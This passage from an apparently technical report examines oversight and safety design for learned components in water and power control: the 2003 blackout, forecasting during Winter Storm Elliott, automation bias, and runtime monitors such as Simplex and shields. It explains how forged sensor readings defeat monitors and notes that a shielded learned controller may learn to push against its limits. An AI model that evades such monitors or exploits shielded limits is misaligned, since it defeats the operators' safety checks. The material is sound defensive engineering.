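A faulty sensor can make a sound model give a wrong answer. An autoencoder used as a detector reconstructs each sensor's reading from all the readings together, so one bad flow meter may also increase the reconstruction error for the level sensor. A technician may then replace the wrong instrument.

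Late or missing output matters most for the valve controller. If the controller normally holds the tank at 4.6 m and its computer freezes with the valve open, the tank can overflow in about 13 minutes. A missing forecast is less urgent because the PLC can repeat the previous day's pump schedule, though a Sunday schedule may work poorly on Monday.

In a silent failure, a component stops working but the screen keeps showing its last good value. If the town's anomaly detector crashes while the display shows a normal score, the only sign staff have is the absence of alarms. At the middle threshold, the detector raises an alarm about every 17 hours. If alarms come at random, three days without one would happen only about 1% of the time, so an attentive operator might become suspicious. At the high threshold, with about five false alarms a year, a working detector would go a month without one about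 two-thirds of the time. Reducing false alarms therefore makes a crashed detector harder to notice, unless the screen also shows when the last score arrived.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada that was home to about 50 million people. Conventional software failed and no learned component was involved, so the blackout is a precedent for how control rooms respond when their tools stop working, but not evidence about machine learning.

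The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes failures in two control rooms. At about 12:15, the state estimator at MISO, which coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, produced a result with too large an error because it counted an out-of-service power line as working. An analyst corrected this by 13:00. While investigating, he had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

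Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then a second line had failed and the estimator had the wrong status for it too. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, which delayed the work by another 20 minutes. MISO's tools did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the cascade started, lost its alarms shortly after 14:14. Its alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server that ran the program failed. The system moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the first server, saw its programs running and assumed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room,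 where the alarms were still not working.

Most of FirstEnergy's system continued to collect accurate data. But the charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid measurement, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed. For over an hour, nobody there understood that the computers were failing. Relying on outdated information, the operators discounted calls from others about growing trouble. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the alarm system had failed, although such systems can include one.

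Overgrown trees caused FirstEnergy's first major line failures. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, excludes the failed alarm processor from the causes of the blackout. It attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is reasonable as a guide to prevention, but the alarm failure still mattered. FirstEnergy began losing major lines after 15:05, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late to prevent the blackout by disconnecting customers, so working alarms would have given the operators up to 40 minutes to act.

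A learned detector might not have helped. If it checked only one set of readings at a time, it would probably have scored the frozen values as normal, because they were normal when the system recorded them.

### Forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern and central United States just before Christmas 2022, is a well-documented case of models failing on unfamiliar inputs. Grid operators fit their demand forecasting models to past data, so even the simple ones are learned components. Many of PJM's models are neural networks, including the basic one for average days, according to its *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*.

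The figures below come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) and, for MISO and ERCOT, from S&P Global.

| Operator and date | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Shortfall, as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 6% |
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 7% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7% |

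PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no cold as severe as this. The storm also hit on a holiday weekend, when people normally use less electricity. PJM had changed its process to correct for forecasting too much demand on earlier holidays, and that change may have made this error worse.

*Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint staff report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC), covers eight grid operators. Only 8 of their 64 demand forecasts for the two worst days were too high, and the average error was 9.88%, whereas many operators aim for about 3%. Bad weather forecasts explain only part of the error, because operators who reran their models with the correct temperatures still got demand wrong. In severe cold, homes with heat pumps switch to electric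 resistance heating, which can use up to four times as much power at −10°F as at 32°F. A model trained on mild winters has little data on that increase.

Two operators recognised that their models were likely to be wrong, so they added a margin to their forecasts. This crude correction worked, and they had the lowest errors on 24 December.

The consequences are harder to attribute. Operators in the southeast disconnected more than 5,400 MW of customers' demand, the largest deliberate cut in the history of the eastern grid. FERC and NERC attribute this to a shortage of generation, as unplanned losses peaked at 90,500 MW. PJM avoided such cuts, although on the morning of 24 December it had about 46,000 MW of plant in forced outage, roughly five times its forecast error. The low forecasts probably contributed, because operators use forecasts to decide which plants to call on. Many gas-fired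 plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators called on them there was no gas to buy. Higher forecasts might have led operators to call on them earlier.

ERCOT's error had an additional cause, a software upgrade meant to improve forecasts in extreme weather. According to an ERCOT spokesperson cited by S&P Global, the upgrade, in service since 6 December, made the forecasts count the effect of holidays twice. Itron, the supplier, denies that its software was at fault and says ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly. ERCOT noticed the problem before the storm and used other forecasts, but its backup system could use only one weather provider and was less accurate than the Itron models would have been.

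Elliott got this much scrutiny because it threatened the power supply of half a continent. If a small town's detector misses a leak, a public inquiry is unlikely, so these reports are a poor guide to how often smaller components fail.

### When everything fails together

FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it received the same stalled program as the first server. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and it can remove most of the benefit of having a spare. Suppose the town runs two copies of its detector, and each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a faulty update, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as much.

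Different models can also fail for the same reason. PJM (2023) describes a forecasting system that uses 15 models and a weighted average of forecasts from three weather vendors, with dispatchers adjusting the result by hand. Using three vendors protects against one bad weather forecast. But if all 15 models are trained on the same few mild winters, they are likely to underestimate demand in a colder one, and averaging them will not remove the error. The dispatchers are a more independent check if they remember winters colder than those in the training data.

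Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak demand of nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. A fault in a shared update could make several of them schedule too little power on the same day. Each would then seek imports from neighbours that had none to spare. During Winter Storm Elliott, operators with different software were also short of power at the same time, because they faced the same storm with similar gaps in their records.

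A plant is especially exposed when control and monitoring depend on the same model or sensor. Suppose the town's level sensor drifts over several months until it reads 0.5 m too low. The valve controller then fills the tank past the brim, as it would with a forged reading. The detector compares each minute's rise in level with the flow meters. A steady 0.5 m error does not change the rise, so the detector raises no alarm until the tank is overflowing, when water still flows in but the level stops rising. A float switch near the brim would catch this, because it does not depend on the sensor or either model.

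### Telling malfunction from attack

A tank might end the day a metre lower than planned because of the new factory or because somebody falsified the forecaster's weather feed. The operator sees the same level in both cases, and a capable attacker will try to make an attack look like an ordinary fault.

Faults are far more common than attacks, so a fault is usually the better first guess. Suppose the town has 20 unexplained faults a year and one attack every 50 years, or about 1,000 faults for each attack. Staff then find that somebody logged in to the server from an unfamiliar address shortly before the trouble began. If such a login precedes half of all attacks but only one fault in 200, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, and the probability rises from 0.1% to about 9%. That is high enough to justify disconnecting the server from the office network, which causes little disruption,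 but probably not shutting off the water.

The right response to a fault can destroy the evidence of an attack. Restarting a frozen computer, as FirstEnergy's staff did, erases anything an intruder left in its memory. If the tank is safe under manual control, the technician should copy the memory and logs before restarting the computer. With 13 minutes until an overflow, the technician has to close the valve before investigating.

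Afterwards, investigators can compare records that the same fault or intruder is unlikely to have changed together.

| Comparison | If the two agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading and a hand measurement | The instrument works | Someone has tampered with the instrument, or it is broken |
| PLC's own log and the historian | The readings probably reached the historian intact | Someone altered the readings, or a communication fault corrupted them |
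| Installed model file and the vendor's signed copy | Nobody has replaced the file | Tampering, file damage or an update that nobody recorded |
| Original output and a rerun of the same inputs through a saved copy of the model | The error comes from the model or its inputs | A software or timing fault, or tampering with the running program |

If the rerun reproduces the error and the inputs were accurate, investigators still have to examine the training records to distinguish drift and unfamiliar inputs from poisoned training data. Explanation tools such as SHAP, which ERCOT describes, can narrow the search by showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. For the town's forecaster, SHAP might show that an unusually low temperature produced the low forecast. SHAP can't check whether that temperature was correct, but staff could compare it with the weather service's record.

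Investigators of the 2003 blackout had records from outside the failed alarm system, including transcripts of control-room calls and the accurate data that FirstEnergy's computers had continued to send to MISO and a neighbouring utility. A small town could also keep records outside its SCADA server by sending a daily copy of its logs to a computer where the server cannot alter or erase them.

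## Human oversight: what it requires and where it fails

Utilities often rely on a person in the loop to make a learned component safe. In the invented town, that person is an operator who can stop the pump or close the valve whatever the software recommends. The operator will prevent an overflow only if five things are true:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong.
2. The operator has information that does not come from the same model or sensors.
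3. There is enough time to act.
4. The operator can run the plant by hand.
5. The operator has the authority to overrule the software and is willing to use it.

If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59% of the time. In practice they tend to fail together, for example when a new technician is alone on a night shift.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much of this problem before control rooms used machine learning. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens, which is harder than the work that was automated.

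### Approval, veto and review

People use "in the loop" loosely for several arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | What it depends on | Possible use in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The action does not happen | Time to judge every action beforehand | Changing an alarm limit |
| Supervising with a veto | The action goes ahead | Noticing a bad action in time to stop it | The daily pump schedule |
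| Reviewing afterwards | The action has already happened | Good records and reversible actions | Small valve movements within fixed limits |

Requiring an operator to approve each action is the strictest of these forms of oversight, but it is safe only if the process can safely wait for approval. If the software needs permission to close the valve on an overfilling tank and the operator has left the room, the tank overflows.

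Human approval works well when operators have hours to decide. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It checks for line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans to prevent them. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves.

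Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, but many expected to move towards supervision. One favoured gradually reducing the human's role in the energy industry as confidence in a system grows. This is reasonable for routine work, but months of good results under normal conditions are little evidence of how the system will perform in a rare emergency, and the supervisor will have had less practice by the time one occurs.

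### Whether the operator notices

According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring for unlikely faults therefore requires automatic alarms. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Someone also has to notice when the alarms stop working, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003.

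Operators can misjudge warnings by trusting an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard evidence against them, including by assuming that all is well because the system has raised no alarm. Alarm distrust develops when a device has been wrong so often that staff ignore it even when it is right. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) surveyed seven practitioners, three of whom complained of false alarms that sent staff on "wild goose chases".

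The same operator can trust one system too much and another too little. The town's assistant answers correctly 98% of the time, while only about 6% of the detector's merged alarms are real. An operator who always believes the assistant and never believes the detector will be right nearly every time, but will miss the assistant's errors and the real alarms, which are the cases oversight is supposed to catch. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the assistant is unlikely to work for long, since they would have to check 49 correct answers for every wrong one.

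### A second source of information

If a model's readings are false, an operator who checks its output against them will probably make the same mistake. Xia's automatic gate failed when it used the same false readings as the agent, and a person seeing those numbers on a screen would do little better. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. In the town, this could mean sending someone to look into the tank.

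Bainbridge warns that automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the town's inlet can supply 9 m³ a minute, the town draws 3 m³ a minute, and a leak grows by 0.5 m³ a minute each day. The valve controller opens the inlet further every day and keeps the level steady for 12 days. On the thirteenth day the inlet can't supply any more water, and the level starts to fall. An operator watching only the level would see nothing wrong until then, although the inlet flow meter would have shown the leak much earlier.

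Operators cannot realistically retrace a computer's decisions in real time, because a utility usually installs the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. Bainbridge concludes that operators can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. For the valve controller, it is more practical to check whether the water is going where it should than to work out why the model chose a particular valve position.

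### How far 17 minutes go

With the tank at 4.5 m and rising 0.03 m a minute, the operator has about 17 minutes before it overflows. Suppose the operator takes two minutes to respond to the alarm, five to compare the level with the flow meters and one to close the valve from the screen. That leaves nine minutes. If the valve does not respond and a technician has to drive 15 minutes to the tank, the technician arrives about six minutes after the overflow begins. Even a technician sent as soon as the operator responded to the alarm would arrive just as the overflow began.

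These times assume that the operator already knows what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called from other work when the tank level is at 4.5 m has 17 minutes to both understand the process and respond. That may be enough for one tank, where closing the inlet is usually a safe first step, but in a treatment works with many connected stages, stopping one flow can upset several others.

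An alarm at 4.1 m would give the operator 30 minutes, but it would also go off more often when nothing was wrong.

A fault on a power grid can spread within seconds. If an operator must approve an emergency disconnection, the damage may occur before they can respond, so approval offers no protection and may cause harm by delaying the disconnection. A veto is no better, because the operator has too little time to use it. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

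### Running the plant by hand

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly, while under an inexperienced operator it swings above and below the target. Bainbridge uses these findings to explain what happens when skill goes unused. An operator who has watched an automated plant for years may have become inexperienced again, yet has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

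If an operator has to take over from the town's valve controller once every two years, and six operators share the shifts, each will do so about once every 12 years. A more reliable controller would give them less practice, which is why Bainbridge argues that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

The ability to run a plant by hand still matters, and South St. Paul relied on it to keep its water running during the July 2026 attacks. Bainbridge suggests giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. If the town's six operators took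 turns running the tank by hand for an hour a week, each would get nearly nine hours of practice a year at almost no cost.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Giving the operator the final say on paper does not ensure independent judgement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research in which algorithms changed how people weighed evidence and responsibility even though the decision remained formally theirs. The paper covers judges, doctors and recruiters, but operators face similar incentives. An operator can blame the software after following a wrong forecast, but has to explain the decision after overruling a correct one and leaving the town short of water. A utility that wants operators to use their veto should promise not to punish reasonable mistakes.

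Flight simulator experiments offer some guidance on how to encourage independent judgement. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection that reviews them, reports that making people responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias. Crews were as susceptible as people deciding alone. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better. A town with little money could therefore try a short training session before hiring a second operator for the night shift.

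Operators may also overrule automation too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Control-room experiments suggest that decision-support tools can help operators. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants handle various faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had a system that detected departures from normal operation and recommended procedures suited to the plant's current state. In the scenarios tested, the system reduced perceived workload and increased participants' awareness of what was happening.

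Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment with a tool that helps nuclear operators identify the right procedure. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. With the tool, errors and decision time both fell by 25%, and decision accuracy rose by 18%. But in a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

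Comparing people with and without a tool measures its overall value but doesn't show how they respond when it is wrong. Medicine offers more direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

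| Experience of the radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. These percentages cannot be applied to control rooms, because a mammogram does not change while somebody looks at it and an operator may have other instruments to consult. The suggestions were also wrong often. People might trust a real tool more if it made fewer errors, which could make them less likely to catch the remaining ones.

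*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. If these effects held in general, the feedback would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. A tool can therefore pass a test of average performance even if it makes the most dangerous cases worse.

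Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested this with images of dark and light cells. On the images where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants without any AI made errors 4% of the time. With the AI, the error rate was 35% for those who received no warning and 32% for those who did. The warning made more difference in a second phase, where error rates on such images were 24% without the warning and 15% with it, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. The task was simple and did not involve running a plant, so this study is weaker evidence about operators than the flight simulations are.

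The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with students, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. Utilities could sensibly use the same method to test how people respond to wrong AI advice, using students to find the likely problems and a smaller number of real operators to confirm them.

### Whether explanations help

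If operators trust advice too much or too little, showing them the reasons behind it may help. Subhash Lakshminarayana, an engineer at the University of Warwick, told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI could be a key tool for grid operators making control-room decisions. For an anomaly detector, the explanation is usually an attribution, a score for how much each sensor or actuator contributed to the alarm. If the attribution is right, the operator knows where to look first.

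Fung and colleagues found that attribution methods often fail to identify the instrument an attacker manipulated. They tested five detectors and eight attribution methods on data from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and a simulated chemical plant. In fewer than 39% of attacks, the highest-ranked sensor or actuator was the manipulated one. When they ranked instruments by the detector's prediction error alone, at least a quarter of the manipulated ones were not in the top ten. Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier reported locating eight out of ten SWaT attacks from a few top-ranked instruments, but had not tested the method on the dataset's other attacks.

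The main difficulty is timing. The neural-network detectors examined the latest 50 readings, so an attribution made just after an attack begins relies mostly on normal data. If the alarm comes late, the rest of the plant has already reacted. In the town, a forged low level reading makes the controller open the valve, and the attribution may then point to the inlet flow meter, which is working correctly. Attributions were usually best when the alarm came 50 to 100 seconds after the attack began, but one detector caught only 10 of its 103 attacks in that interval. Manipulated on/off devices, such as some pumps and valves, were particularly hard to identify.

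Combining several attribution methods worked better than using any single one, especially 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. That delay would be acceptable at the tank but too long for a grid fault that lasts a few seconds.

More specialised methods may do better. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that general-purpose tools such as SHAP are impractical for large water systems because they score instruments separately and miss the interactions between sensors and pumps, which its own method models. However, results from *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) suggest the problem remains difficult. On a measure based on the three highest-ranked instruments, one version of its method received the maximum score for 13 of 36 SWaT attacks and zero for 14.

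An imperfect list of suspect instruments can still be useful. Fung and colleagues asked their seven practitioners to rate the usefulness of hypothetical lists from 1 to 5, and the practitioners preferred longer lists with fewer omissions. A list of two instruments that omitted the responsible one 40% of the time averaged 2.0, while a list of 20 that omitted it 10% of the time averaged 3.1. Listing all 34 instruments averaged 2.4. Most of the practitioners worked in security or engineering, and only one was an operator supervisor. The survey did not test whether the lists would help them find a fault sooner.

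At four minutes each, the town's operator could check only four of those 20 suspect instruments before the tank overflowed. It makes more sense to close the valve first and use the list afterwards. Fung and colleagues similarly recommend using attributions to investigate incidents from stored data, when staff can try different starting times.

Explanations also do not reliably prevent automation bias. Participants in the radiography experiment saw a heatmap along with the AI's decision, and their accuracy still fell when the AI was wrong. That result does not isolate the heatmap's effect, so the heatmap could have helped a little or reduced accuracy further.

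A better test would record each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for drone security and distinguishes warranted reliance on the AI from blind reliance. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 cases where the town's operators were right at first, and they keep their answer in 15. If they keep it in only 10 with a new explanation screen, the screen has made them worse at resisting bad advice, even if they say they like it.

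Lamberts and colleagues found very little research on what operators do after an industrial intrusion alert, and attribute this partly to operators' secrecy. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage utilities to explore explanation tools but say it is still an open question whether these tools are adequate for operational technology.

### Which decisions should wait for a person

NERC's inquiries into the 2003 blackout and Winter Storm Elliott support involving operators, although neither event was a test of AI oversight. If human decisions and inaction caused the blackout, as NERC concluded, better decisions could have prevented it. During Elliott, staff at the two grid operators that added a margin to their forecasts had hours to act and knew something about severe cold that the forecasting models had not learned.

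The case against waiting for a person to act is just as strong when those conditions are absent. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. She argues against building the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also favours automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is an option only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

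These arguments apply to different decisions, so a utility can accept both. The town's operators should decide whether to believe a forecast during a drought, because they have time to call the weather service and may know about a watering ban. The pump should stop automatically at a dangerous level, without their approval. If it stops with the tank at 4.5 m, the remaining 900 m³ of water will last nearly 11 hours at typical summer demand, which gives someone ample time to find out why it stopped and decide when to restart it.

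## Designs that limit what a learned component can do

An automatic stop on the town's pump protects the street regardless of why the water rose, and an engineer can test the stop without understanding the learned valve controller. More generally, if a simple, separate mechanism blocks the harm, engineers don't have to prove that the learned component is correct, which they couldn't do for most learned components.

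Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the idea "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast program but only lets it reorder the items, not change, add or delete them. It then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

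Valve commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether 40% open was the right position. Sha proposes a weaker check of whether the plant could still recover after carrying out the command. The system rejects commands that fail this check and accepts the rest, though some may still be wrong.

The argument has four premises:

1. Engineers know the plant's limits and how fast it can approach them.
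2. The monitor receives true readings.
3. The plant has a safe state to go to.
4. The override works before the plant reaches the limit.

### The Simplex architecture

Monitors that override a complex controller in this way are a form of runtime assurance. An early version, the Simplex architecture, came from industrial control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve its product. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last change to the PLC code had shut the process down. Simplex was meant to make such changes safe, even if the new software had errors.

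Simplex has a complex controller, a simple backup and a rule for switching between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule roughly as follows:

command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup's command

A state is in the safe set only if the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer brake in time to avoid it.

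For the town's tank, the limit is the brim at 5.0 m and the backup closes the inlet valve. Suppose the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, the valve takes 60 seconds to close, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 m. At the greatest net inflow the water rises by 0.0005 m a second. In the worst case it passes the switching level just after a check, so it keeps rising for 10 seconds before the monitor reacts and for 60 more while the valve closes:

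rise before the valve is shut = 0.0005 × (10 + 60) = 0.035 m

latest switching level = 5.0 − 0.035 − 0.05 = 4.915 m

The monitor has to take over by the time the reading reaches 4.915 m. That setting leaves no margin, so a cautious engineer might choose 4.8 m. The valve controller normally holds the tank at 4.6 m, so neither setting would interfere with it.

The calculation does not depend on the valve controller, which could be a neural network with a million parameters or a technician typing numbers. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage of runtime assurance. The monitor does not become harder to check as the controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the check when the controller changes, which would greatly benefit a town that retrains its controller every month.

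However, a monitor enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. A controller that kept the valve shut would empty the tank without reaching 4.915 m, so the town also needs a low limit and a backup that can open the valve as well as close it. Opening and closing the valve rapidly could cause pressure surges that burst a pipe while the level looked normal, so the town would need a third limit on how fast and how often the valve moves.

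The practical evidence for these designs comes mostly from outside utilities. Sha and colleagues built a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into its control software. They report that the bugs could not make the control worse. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one derived from the Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

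Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have worked the same way if a learned controller had failed instead of a pilot. This rescue shows that the design can work, but not how often it fails or intervenes needlessly. The applications that Hobbs and colleagues list are mostly vehicles and robots, and include no water, gas or power plants.

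### How each premise can fail

Suppose the town fits a stronger pump that doubles the greatest net inflow, and nobody updates the monitor. The water now rises 0.07 m before the valve shuts. If the sensor reads 0.05 m too low, switching at 4.915 m is too late, and about 7 m³ overflows. The monitor would need to switch at 4.88 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model behind it. Engineers can guard against this by allowing for a range of behaviour, as the tank calculation does with its greatest inflow and largest sensor error, but they still have to revise that range when the plant changes.

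This is harder in a plant with several controllers, because one monitor's limits may depend on another's. The tank monitor relies on the pump never exceeding a certain flow. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes contracts between components. In the town, the pump's monitor would guarantee a maximum flow, which the tank's monitor could then assume.

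False readings defeat the monitor more completely. If someone forges the level reading to be 0.5 m too low, the valve controller overfills the tank. The monitor uses the same sensor, so it reads 4.5 m when the tank is full to the brim and does nothing. Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the controllers can observe the state of the plant. Xia's automatic gate failed in the same way when it shared the agent's false readings.

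The town can close its inlet and draw on its tank for hours, but some processes have no safe state that is easy to reach. A grid operator who disconnects an overloaded line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too, and disconnecting a hospital to protect the grid can hurt people. The backup for such a process has to keep it running well enough rather than just switch it off, which makes the backup harder to keep simple.

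An override can also be too slow. If the town's valve motor wears until closing takes five minutes, the water rises 0.155 m above the switching level, and up to 24 m³ spills. If the valve jams, the monitor's close commands have no effect.

A float switch helps with most of these failures. Suppose the town hangs one in the tank at 4.95 m and wires it to the pump's power supply, bypassing the PLC. When the water lifts the float, the pump stops. The switch uses neither the level sensor nor the valve, so forged readings and a jammed valve don't affect it. It has no network connection, so an attacker would have to go to the tank to disable it. Even with the stronger pump, the switch stops the pump 50 seconds before the water would reach the brim. This kind of switch cannot help a plant that has no safe state. A float can also stick without anyone noticing, so staff have to lift it by hand from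 time to time and check that the pump stops.

Separation has to extend to the computers. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or backup, and that both always run on time. If the town's monitor ran on the same computer as the learned controller, a frozen processor could stop both. The learned controller should also have no direct connection to the valve. In the 1995 design, all communication between the complex software and the equipment passes through a safety unit, because the unit could not otherwise hold the plant in a safe state. In the town, the PLC can serve as the safety unit while the learned controller runs on a separate machine.

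### Safety filters for learned controllers

Simplex gives the complex controller full authority or none. A safety filter instead corrects each command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. The filter lets this value fall only slowly when it is already small.

For the tank, the barrier could be h = 4.9 − level, with the rule

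rise in metres per second ≤ 0.01 × h

At 4.85 m, h is 0.05 and the rule allows a rise of 0.0005 m a second, which is the full rate. At 4.88 m it allows 0.0002 m a second, or a net inflow of 2.4 m³ a minute, and at 4.9 m it allows no rise. The valve therefore closes gradually instead of closing all at once at one level, and the last 0.1 m allows for sensor error and the valve's delay. However, applying the rule requires knowing how much each valve position changes the flow, whereas the Simplex calculation required only the worst case.

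With one valve, this takes a line of arithmetic, but in a plant with many valves and pumps, the filter has to find the smallest safe correction to all of them at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists this computing load as a drawback of barrier filters, along with chattering, in which commands flip rapidly back and forth. Another method, which calculates every state the plant could reach next, also requires a lot of computation and can greatly overestimate the range of those states. The paper describes Simplex as the better choice where computing power is scarce and deadlines are tight, as they are on most PLCs. It also proposes its own Simplex design, so its comparison is not neutral.

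Developers can use the same tools while they train a controller by reinforcement learning. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches, which are to change the training objective so that the controller avoids risk, or to place a filter, often called a shield, between the controller and the plant. A penalty for overflowing the tank only makes overflows rarer, whereas a shield prevents them entirely if its four premises hold.

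A shield may also lead the program to learn unsafe behaviour. If the shield blocks every overflow in training, the program never learns the consequences of one and may learn to push against the limit. It would then be dangerous if someone later removed the shield or set it wrongly. Developers can reduce this risk by penalising the program each time the shield steps in, and a buyer should ask how often the shield does so. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in a controller but cannot be the only source of it.

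### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification of a neural network is an attempt to prove that every input within a stated range produces an acceptable output. The town might want a proof that, for every level reading from 4.8 to 5.0 m and every flow from 0 to 9 m³ a minute, the network commands the valve to close. Testing can only sample these combinations, but a proof covers all of them, including the unusual ones that an attacker would search for.

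Neural networks are hard to verify because there can be so many cases to check. In a common type of network, each unit outputs zero below some threshold and follows a straight line above it. Once a verifier fixes which units are above their thresholds, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 20 units can have up to about a million combinations of units above and below their thresholds, and 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

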